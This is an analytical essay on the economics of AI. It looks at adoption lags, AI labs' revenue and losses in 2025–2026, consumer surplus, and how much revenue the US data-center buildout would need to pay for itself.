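The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached half about two decades later, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. In a San Francisco Fed letter (2026), Mary Daly measures the delay from the scientific discoveries of the 1830s and puts it at nearly 100 years.

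This history supports the idea that a technology can work well long before people learn to organise around it. But it also counts against expecting the gains by 2030, because a 40-year delay from ChatGPT's launch would last until 2062.

AI should spread faster than electric motors did in factories. Factory owners had good reason to keep a usable building until it wore out, whereas a firm can try a new AI product in an afternoon. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects the gains to appear in productivity statistics after five to eight years, which means between late 2027 and late 2030 if we count from ChatGPT's launch. Messer founded an AI company, and the forecast is more an informed guess than an estimate, but even this optimistic schedule leaves little time for a boom before 2030. Motors and power supplies also kept improving during those 40 years, so we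 can't tell from this precedent how much of the gain came from discovering new uses and how much from better technology.

### Are people finding new uses?

If people were discovering many new uses for AI, their requests should become more varied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues find that ChatGPT Enterprise users try it for a wider range of tasks at work, including legal work, planning and market research, but most of their messages still come from a small group of tasks such as technical writing, digital work and drafting messages.

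Use of Claude's consumer product has become more varied. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of conversations in February, down from 24 percent three months earlier. But among customers who connect their own software to Claude, the share made up by the top ten tasks rose from 28 to 33 percent between August 2025 and February 2026.

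Programmers moved some of their work to Claude Code, and new users arrived with everyday questions about things like sports and home maintenance. These changes, rather than people discovering new uses, seem to explain why use of the consumer product became more varied. Almost every task had appeared in Anthropic's earlier data, and the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks barely changed from 49 percent.

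Scientists also concentrate on familiar uses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's study of about 207,000 research sessions, data analysis made up 33.7 percent of sessions in Claude and 48.1 percent in Claude Code. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6 percent of their time on data analysis. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing it.

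This suggests that known uses are spreading faster than people are finding new ones. But new uses are hard to see in the records. Anthropic sorts work into a US government list of tasks that people already do, so a new kind of work ends up in the closest old category. The same method would have classified the first uses of electronic spreadsheets as bookkeeping, although managers could soon use them to test business plans in ways that few had tried on paper.

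### Where are the new products?

Sceptics can reasonably ask why there are so few popular new products after several years of capable models. AI has helped people publish many more apps, but Demirer and colleagues found that people do not spend more time in total using new apps.

One reply is that much of the new software never reaches an app store. Anthropic interviewed 58 business customers for the November 2026 report *Working with AI*. According to Head Topics' Japanese summary, of 100 internal programs customers had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. People in nontechnical jobs built many such tools for their own offices. A clinic's program for sorting referrals, for example, could save its staff hours every week without anyone outside the clinic hearing of it.

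This explains the lack of new apps but not the lack of extra output. If such tools were both common and valuable, more executives should have noticed a gain in their firm's productivity, but nine in ten had noticed none by early 2026. The tools may have spread since then, because coding agents improved a lot during 2026. Anthropic's customers are also more enthusiastic about AI than most firms.

Reliability is a harder problem for the overhang argument. People may have already thought of many of the remaining uses and rejected them because models make too many mistakes. No company could use a payroll system that pays only 95 percent of employees correctly, however well the product around it is designed. In such cases, the value depends on better models.

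A product can sometimes get reliable work out of an unreliable model. Suppose a model solves a problem 80 percent of the time and a computer can check the answer perfectly. If the model gets three independent attempts, at least one will be right 99.2 percent of the time. Retrying works well for code with good tests, but not for legal advice, where checking an answer can take as long as writing it, or when the model makes the same mistake every time.

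Some uses of AI work well enough but cost too much. OpenAI's Sora app, which let people create short videos from a written description, attracted a large audience when it launched in 2025. But videos need far more computing than text, and OpenAI let people make many of them for free. The company has since closed Sora. The app's popularity showed that people liked making videos with AI, but it didn't show that they would pay enough to cover the cost.

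Cheaper computing could eventually revive such products. If a video costs ten times what its user would pay, a fivefold annual fall in cost would close the gap in about 17 months. At Zhu's rate of 40 percent a year, it would take four and a half years, so the product might only just become viable by 2030, or might take longer. Both rates come from text models, and the cost of video could fall faster or slower.

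### Keeping the model fixed

Researchers could test the overhang argument directly by giving people a fixed model and measuring what they achieve with it over time. This is possible with models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 office workers into two groups. The first group keeps the same model for two years, while the second gets every new model. Both can change their tools, instructions and the way they organise their work. At the start, AI saves each worker an hour a week. After two years, it saves 2.5 hours in the first group and four hours in the second. Of the second group's three-hour gain, 1.5 hours would come from finding better ways to use the old model and 1.5 from having better models.

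A third group could wait until the second year to start using the old model. If these workers immediately saved two hours a week, most of the gain would come from ideas and tools that spread easily. If they saved only one hour at first, each worker would have to learn from experience, and the gains would spread more slowly.

The researchers would need to measure the value of the work as well as the time saved, since an important new use might take longer than the old work. They would also have to persuade people to keep using an old model while their colleagues got better ones. METR had similar trouble when programmers refused to work without AI.

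The closest available data are in Anthropic's March report. It compares people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was 3 points when both groups did the same kinds of tasks, and about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

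This is some evidence that people learn to get more from the same model. However, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before six months. Early users may also have been more skilled from the start. Even if experience caused the whole difference, it would add only about four successes per 100 conversations. That figure excludes the value of any new kinds of work that experienced users had learned to attempt.

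## What customers pay for AI and what it is worth to them

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew 20-fold, from about $6.5 billion at the end of 2024 to about $130 billion by October 2026. Customers are willing to pay for AI, even though few executives have noticed a gain in their firms' productivity. But revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to its users, because most of them pay nothing and competition can push prices far below a product's value.

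### Revenue since 2023

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports the results up to June.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures mostly come from documents it gave investors, which newspapers obtained. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports a second-quarter operating loss of $10.1 billion, equal to 150 percent of revenue, which implies revenue of about $6.7 billion. The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses* puts first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion and the second-quarter increase at 18 percent. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025) puts OpenAI's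 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* (2026) says that $1 trillion would be almost 80 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which implies revenue of about $13 billion that year.

Most of the annualized figures come from Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, published the company's figures for the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

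| Period | OpenAI: booked revenue | OpenAI: operating result | OpenAI: annualized revenue | Anthropic: booked revenue | Anthropic: operating result | Anthropic: annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 2 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0.09 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | – | 5.5 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 13 | – | Over 20 | 4.6 | −8.1 | 9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | – | Over 25 (February) | 4.7 | −1.7 | 19 (March) |
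| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | −10.1 | – | 11.6 | +1.0 | 47 (May) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | −10.9 | 50 | 17.0 | −0.6 | 71 |
| Latest | – | – | 50 (end of November) | – | – | 81 (end of October) |

The companies' combined revenue was about $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $18 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third. The quarterly increase was fairly steady, at $8 billion and then $9 billion, while the growth rate fell from about 76 to 47 percent. Anthropic's growth slowed more sharply. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its monthly growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

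The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses is even wider than the table shows. OpenAI's third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. Anthropic's adjusted result, which is closer to OpenAI's measure, was a profit of about 11 percent of revenue, or nearly $1.9 billion, judging by Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*.

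Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving them. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, and research used up the rest. PitchBook's analyst had estimated that Anthropic kept only 44 percent after direct costs. That is close to the 41 percent it had left in the third quarter after paying for all its computing, including research, when it took in $1.70 for every dollar of computing.

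### How $50 billion became $70 billion

OpenAI calculates annualized revenue much as Anthropic does, by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. A company that earns $2 billion a month from subscriptions and $1.5 billion from usage would report $42 billion. If usage rose by a fifth for one month, it would report $45.6 billion, even if usage then returned to normal.

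In late September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the company had told investors its annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

The confusion began when OpenAI's investors tried to compare it with Anthropic, whose revenue includes the cut that its cloud partners keep. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains that investors adjusted OpenAI's sales in the same way and got $40 billion for August. OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70 percent. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), they applied this growth to the $40 billion and got $68 billion.

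Both figures can describe the same sales. Suppose customers pay OpenAI $45.5 billion a year directly and pay Microsoft $22.5 billion for OpenAI's models, of which Microsoft passes on a fifth, or $4.5 billion. OpenAI then receives $50 billion, but customers spend $68 billion. The actual mix is less clear. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) cites a source who said the higher figure also included gross revenue from partnerships with companies like Nvidia. The higher figure is a better measure of demand for OpenAI's models, while the lower one better reflects how much money OpenAI has to pay its bills.

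Anthropic's revenue is also lower after subtracting its partners' cut. Cloud companies handled 48 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026, and its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). That increase alone is about 17 percent of revenue, and subtracting the same share from its annualized revenue at the end of September leaves about $59 billion. So Anthropic was ahead either way, with roughly $71 billion against $68 billion before the partners' cut and $59 billion against $50 billion after it.

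### Why OpenAI's sales stalled

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter, Hindustan Times reports. In October it had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). It had also missed sales targets earlier in the year, after losing coding and business customers to Anthropic.

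Booked revenue can still rise for a while after annualized revenue stalls. If annualized revenue held at $50 billion, OpenAI would book $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Its total for 2026 would be about $35 billion, which is what it has told investors to expect, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). The $105 billion it expects in 2027 would be harder to reach, because annualized revenue would have to average more than twice its November level.

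People familiar with the company mostly blamed the stall in revenue on the weak debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Unless sales rose in October and then fell back, they had already been flat for almost seven weeks by then. The lack of a new model before that date may have done more harm. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's safety standards, so customers got no new top model between September and mid-November. When GPT-6.2 did launch, OpenAI mistakenly undercounted most subscribers' use of it, which gave heavy users less reason to buy extra credits.

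There is better evidence that customers moved to rivals. Freedom Bunker describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s. Carollo and colleagues point out that such services attract sophisticated, heavy users, so the average customer probably switches less readily.

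Anthropic's sales fit this explanation. Its annualized revenue grew by only $6 billion in August and September combined, when GPT-6 was winning customers, but by $10 billion in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi blames the weak summer on models that users disliked. He expected growth to recover because Opus 5.5, released in September, was the best model available. The timing supports his account, although Anthropic says demand also tends to dip in summer.

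Falling prices probably reduced sales growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, so customers would have to run about 67 percent more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. Based on the costs in OpenAI's own tests, a customer could cut its bill for long assignments by more than two thirds by switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

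Anthropic argues that lower prices bring in more business. After it cut the price of a model in November 2025, its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 to 132 percent. The Irish Times doubts that this is a good guide to the present market, since cheaper models have improved a lot in 2026. Claude Code also grew rapidly in the same months, so the price cut may have contributed little to the increase. Still, Anthropic grew by 14 percent in October despite its recent cuts, so lower prices alone can't explain why OpenAI did not grow.

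If OpenAI's revenue was flat throughout October, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue still rose from $121 billion to $131 billion that month. That is an increase of about $0.8 billion in monthly revenue, close to the average monthly increase of $0.9 billion earlier in the year. This growth is some evidence against the possibility that demand is running out, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raised for Claude Code after Anthropic's slower third quarter. The comparison covers only October, so a wider slowdown in November remains possible.

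Saturation is more plausible for consumer subscriptions. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT in the third quarter, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, and that the number had risen only slightly. Some large customers are also making their own AI. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that Meta and Microsoft, both major customers of Anthropic, now use in-house tools more. That lowers AI companies' revenue without reducing the use of AI.

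The most likely explanation is that OpenAI lost business customers to a better rival while it had no new top model, and price cuts made the loss harder to offset. That is less worrying for AI as a whole than a general fall in demand would be, but it also means a company can lose its lead within weeks.

### Who pays, and for what

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses that pay by usage. These customers accounted for about $13.1 billion, or 80 percent, of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

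A small number of customers provide most of the revenue. Sacra, a site that collects data on private companies, reports that 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. They spent about $2.2 million each on average and accounted for 74 percent of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for around a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

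Much of the growth comes from writing software and handling office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year early in 2026, when Anthropic's total was about $14 billion. These figures understate the importance of coding, because other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor, also use Claude. In the Irish Times' view, AI companies are still looking for a way into a much larger market beyond programming.

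Some customers pay Anthropic so they can build competing products through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic told investors that sales for this purpose made up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue and that it had cut them substantially in the third quarter. These sales show that Claude's answers are valuable, but not that anyone has used them to produce more.

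OpenAI depends more on consumers, although businesses account for a growing share of its sales. If its 100 million paying users each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, about half its annualized revenue. This is a rough estimate, because some plans cost less and others far more.

OpenAI also began selling adverts in ChatGPT in 2026. It said in December that this business had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, but Gupta reports that the figure was based on a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest for online shopping. OpenAI took in about $8 million from adverts that day. Friar warned that it would take time for this to become a steady rate. Even at that rate, adverts would bring in only about $2.50 a year per weekly user, compared with $240 from a subscriber paying $20 a month.

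### What people would accept to give up AI

More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, so revenue is a poor measure of what they get from it. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. If a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20, her surplus is $30. If she uses a free version that is just as good, her surplus is $50.

For ordinary products, economists can estimate surplus from how much people buy at different prices. Free products have no such prices, so researchers offer people money to stop using them. For AI, they offer each person a randomly chosen amount to give it up for the next month. Suppose 30 percent of people accept $10, half accept $40 and 80 percent accept $150. The median value is then $40, but the average is higher, because a few people would give up AI only for a very large sum.

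People may answer carelessly if the offer isn't real. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers therefore paid some participants to give up Facebook and checked that they did.

Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the approach to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They reported that US users would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month, or about $97 billion for 82 million users over all of 2024. The main AI companies earned around $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year.

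Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put AI's value to its users at $172 billion a year by early 2026 and found that the median value per user had tripled in a year. The total rose much less than the median, which suggests that ordinary users were catching up with a minority of enthusiasts. The total is about half a percent of US GDP, more than the 0.3 percent that Furman thinks data centers have added. But it is a different kind of gain, because nobody can tax it or spend it on wages or chips.

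The estimate may also be too high. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so a user who asks for $98 to give up AI might refuse to pay even $30 for it. Some users were probably thinking of AI's value in their jobs, and GDP may already include the extra work they do with it.

People may also want a product mainly because everyone else has it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave. The same could apply to AI if, for example, job applicants use it only to keep up with other applicants' polished letters. On the other hand, the surplus figures leave out users in other countries and most of the gains to businesses.

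### How little innovators keep

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, estimated that US companies that introduced new technology between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2.2 percent of its total value. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) bases this estimate on a comparison of the gains from productivity growth with companies' profits above a normal return on their capital.

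Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the gain to society from their inventions, and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others copy them. At those rates, if an invention is worth $100 a year to society, its maker earns an extra $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $2.30 in the sixth.

In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI adds about $2.8 trillion to US GDP in 2030. If the companies behind it together kept 2.2 percent of that, they would earn about $62 billion in extra profit that year. In the modest scenario, which adds $540 billion, they would earn about $12 billion. The 2.2 percent is an average over thousands of innovations, many of which anyone could copy, so a company with a real lead could keep far more. Some of the profit might go to chip makers rather than the companies that build the models.

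Competition can make AI very valuable to users but unprofitable for its makers. Suppose law firms check ten million contracts a year at $100 each. An AI company spends $300 million a year developing a model that does the work just as well and costs $10 per contract to run. As the only seller, the company charges $60 per contract. Then a rival spends $300 million a year on an equally good model with the same running cost, and the two undercut each other until the price is $12. The law firms now save $880 million a year, while the two companies together earn $20 million above their running costs and spend $600 million on development.

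| | One seller | Two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per contract | $60 | $12 |
| Law firms' total saving | $400 million | $880 million |
| AI companies' revenue | $600 million | $120 million |
| Cost of running the models | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of developing the models | $300 million | $600 million |
| AI companies' combined profit | $200 million | −$580 million |

The models do the same work in both cases. With two sellers, the law firms save more than twice as much, but AI revenue falls by 80 percent and the makers lose $580 million. An investor looking only at revenue would think demand for AI had collapsed.

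Lower prices would normally attract more work, but that might not be enough to cover the two companies' development costs. At a margin of $2 per contract, they would have to check 300 million contracts a year to do so, 30 times as many as before. One of them would probably give up, and the other could then raise its price.

Anthropic earns an 85 percent margin on serving customers, so its prices are still far above its running costs. It said in its filing that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, which gave it little reason to compete on price. More data centers could increase price competition, and the swings in OpenRouter spending suggest that at least some customers readily switch to whichever model offers the best value.

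Mary Meeker's investment firm, Bond Capital, warned in 2025 that general-purpose language models looked like "commodity businesses with venture-scale burn", Silicon UK reported. In other words, rivals could offer much the same product for less while developers were still spending enormous sums. Free models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, would put the most pressure on prices. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6 percent of the US businesses in one dataset used the platforms associated with such models, but that these models' share on low-cost routing services had recently grown quickly.

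## How much revenue the data-center buildout needs

The data centers that technology companies are building will pay for themselves only if customers spend far more on AI than they do now. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the US will add 183 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2032. That capacity would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $131 billion in October 2026.

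### How much companies are spending

The five hyperscalers' combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), and by September Van Nieuwerburgh expected more than $800 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

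Van Nieuwerburgh, who teaches finance and real estate at Columbia Business School, projects US investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), investment in railways was equal to 2.24 percent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, and investment in telecoms to 1.1 percent from 1996 to 2003. The comparison is rough because the historical figures come from different kinds of data and the railway figure leaves out locomotives and carriages.

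The $10.3 trillion projection looks high, even though it already assumes that companies will never complete about 227 gigawatts of their announced projects, more than they would finish by 2032. Kshirsagar uses Goldman Sachs estimates that put US data-center investment at $304 billion in 2025 and $581 billion in 2026. To reach $10.3 trillion, investment would have to average almost $1.6 trillion a year for the next six years, 2.7 times its 2026 level. If it instead grew by 16 percent a year, as Kshirsagar assumes, the eight-year total would be about $6.9 trillion.

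A Wells Fargo analyst quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* said most investors now think AI capital spending will slow meaningfully in 2028. In October, Van Nieuwerburgh lowered his estimate to nearly $9 trillion.

### What one campus has to earn

A data center's size usually means the electrical power it can draw. A campus that draws 1 gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 850,000 American homes. It costs about $41 billion, an estimate scaled up from Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a smaller campus. That total consists of $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for the buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

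The owner has to recover that money before the equipment and buildings wear out or become obsolete, and also wants a return, since the same money could have earned something elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh's model uses a return of 10 percent a year before any borrowing, a six-year life for computing equipment, and running costs equal to half of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The table applies these assumptions to one campus and adds a 20-year life for the buildings and power infrastructure.

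| Item | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the cost of computing equipment | $28 billion over 6 years | 4.67 |
| Recovering the cost of buildings and power | $13 billion over 20 years | 0.65 |
| Return on the investment | 10% of $41 billion | 4.10 |
| Cash needed after running costs | Sum of the above | 9.42 |
| Running costs | Half of revenue | 9.42 |
| **Revenue needed** | | **18.83** |

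This method slightly overstates the revenue needed because it includes a return on the full $41 billion every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. If the owner instead receives equal annual payments, as on a mortgage, the campus needs about $16 billion a year.

Half of revenue seems about right for running costs, judging by Anthropic's accounts. Electricity for the campus costs only about $0.6 billion a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, but what AI's customers pay also has to cover the developers' staff, marketing and fees to partners. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, sales of $18.8 billion would pay for about $11.1 billion of computing. That would cover the $9.4 billion and leave $1.7 billion for electricity and upkeep.

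### From one campus to $3.7 trillion

If each one-gigawatt campus needs $18.8 billion in revenue a year, 183 of them would need about $3.4 trillion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $3.7 trillion. CNA reports his calculation that revenue would have to grow roughly 80 percent a year to reach $3.7 trillion from about $100 billion. Starting from $131 billion, it would have to grow about 75 percent a year for six years.

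OpenAI and Anthropic are currently growing faster than the required 75 percent a year, which is just under 5 percent a month. Their combined annualized revenue rose by about 8 percent in October. But fast-growing companies rarely keep up the same percentage growth as they get larger. If the two kept adding the same dollar amount each month as in 2026, they would reach only about $0.9 trillion by the end of 2032, a quarter of the requirement.

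Some of the shortfall is less serious than it looks. Other companies sell AI too, and hyperscalers use some of the computing themselves. Meta, for example, can profit from a data center by using it to choose better adverts, without selling any AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is also what the data centers must earn once they are fully operating, so those that open in 2032 would have longer to reach it.

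Still, the total revenue needed is equivalent to 9 percent of US GDP in 2032, about as much as Americans will spend on food, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …*. Foreign customers would pay for part of it, but they can also buy AI that runs in other countries.

### If chips last three years

The result depends heavily on the six-year life, because computing equipment makes up two thirds of the cost. The table repeats the calculation for shorter lives.

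| Life of computing equipment | Cost to recover each year | Revenue needed per campus |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $4.7 billion | $18.8 billion |
| 4 years | $7.0 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 3 years | $9.3 billion | $28.2 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh's model is even more sensitive to how long equipment lasts. In the October version, reported by EconoTimes, the revenue required nationally rises from $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion a year if equipment lasts three years instead of six.

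A chip's economic life depends on how long customers will pay enough to use it, even though the chip may keep working for many years. A new chip can do more work with the same electricity, so the rental price of old ones should fall. Kshirsagar doubts hyperscalers' claim that their servers last five or six years.

So far, rental prices support the hyperscalers. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 45 percent between December 2025 and October 2026, even though Nvidia has since released two newer generations, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. Someone who expected the chip to last three years would have predicted a steep fall.

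But the price may be high only because computing is scarce. Griffin, who founded the investment firm Citadel, warns that rental prices would go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand. Once a chip is installed, renting it out for another hour costs little, so an owner with idle chips would rather accept a very low price than earn nothing. Telecoms companies had this problem after they laid too much fibre-optic cable around 2000. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that today's shortage is a poor guide to prices after the data centers now under construction open.

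### Is revenue catching up?

Investors have worried about this gap for years. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that AI companies would need $600 billion in annual revenue, about $500 billion more than he thought they were likely to earn. He doubled Nvidia's expected annualized sales of $150 billion to include the cost of the rest of the data center, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50 percent margin.

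Cahn's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because both spending and revenue have since grown several times over. He also compared a year's purchases with a year's revenue, although the chips would earn money for several years. Later calculations spread the cost over the life of the equipment.

*The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026), from the investor newsletter InvestorPlace, reports an estimate by the research firm Exponential View. It puts annualized revenue from generative AI outside China at $175 billion by mid-2026. That is $1.32 for every dollar of annual depreciation on AI infrastructure, up from less than a dollar a year earlier. InvestorPlace argues that skeptics are running out of arguments.

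But covering that loss of value is a low standard. Each year, the one-gigawatt campus loses about $5.3 billion in value and needs $18.8 billion in revenue, or $3.54 for every dollar of lost value. The $1.32 is less than two fifths of that. The ratio could also worsen as new data centers open, because companies don't count a data center's loss of value until it is in use.

### What share of AI's gains the builders need

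Even if AI makes the economy much larger, data-center owners can recover their money only if enough of the gain reaches them. Kshirsagar calculates that US companies would spend $2.88 trillion on computing equipment from 2025 to 2030, and that repaying this over six years would take $480 billion a year, excluding running costs, buildings and any return to investors. Kshirsagar compares the $480 billion with AI's addition to US GDP in each of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030.

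| Scenario | AI's addition to GDP | Share needed to repay the equipment | Share needed with buildings and a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $540 billion | 89% | 180% |
| Substantial | $2.8 trillion | 17% | 35% |
| Extreme | $10.9 trillion | 4% | 9% |

The last column adds the other costs in the same proportions as for the one-gigawatt campus, which roughly doubles the total to $970 billion. In the modest scenario, builders could not earn a normal return even if they received the entire US gain. In the substantial scenario, they would need about a third of the gain, which is possible but would leave less for the firms that use AI and their customers. Sales abroad would make a normal return somewhat easier to earn in both scenarios.

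Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the value their innovations create, but that figure covers only profits above a normal return. The 10 percent here is roughly the normal return itself, so his estimate does not rule out such a share.

AI companies could also earn more by replacing workers and collecting part of what employers used to pay them. The US spends about $16 trillion a year on labour, so even a small share would be a lot of money. Kshirsagar doubts that AI companies can rely on this, because AI has mostly taken over individual tasks rather than whole jobs. Employers, workers and customers also usually share the savings. Firms could avoid paying data centers at all by running smaller models on their own computers.

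The table's bleak result for the modest scenario depends on companies continuing to spend more even as AI disappoints. Equipment bought in 2025 and 2026 accounts for only about $99 billion of the $480 billion a year, and that $99 billion equals 18 percent of the modest scenario's gain. If companies saw by 2027 that AI was adding little to the economy, they could avoid much of the rest by building less, but not all of it, because they have already signed contracts for years ahead.

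### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. Epoch AI found that their infrastructure spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In 2026 the five hyperscalers expect their infrastructure spending to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) puts the difference at $93.4 billion. Oracle is the most stretched, with capital spending in the year to May 2026 equal to 174 percent of its operating cash flow.

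Companies can fill the gap by selling bonds, which are loans from investors. The five raised $260 billion this way between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Mint's *Big tech’s fat profits conceal unsettling cashflows*. That was a quarter of all bond borrowing by listed American companies outside finance.

They can also rent data centers that someone else pays to build. Mint reports that the five had promised $820 billion in future rent for unbuilt data centers, up from $270 billion a year earlier. This rent does not appear as debt on their balance sheets, although the companies have to pay it much as they would repay a loan.

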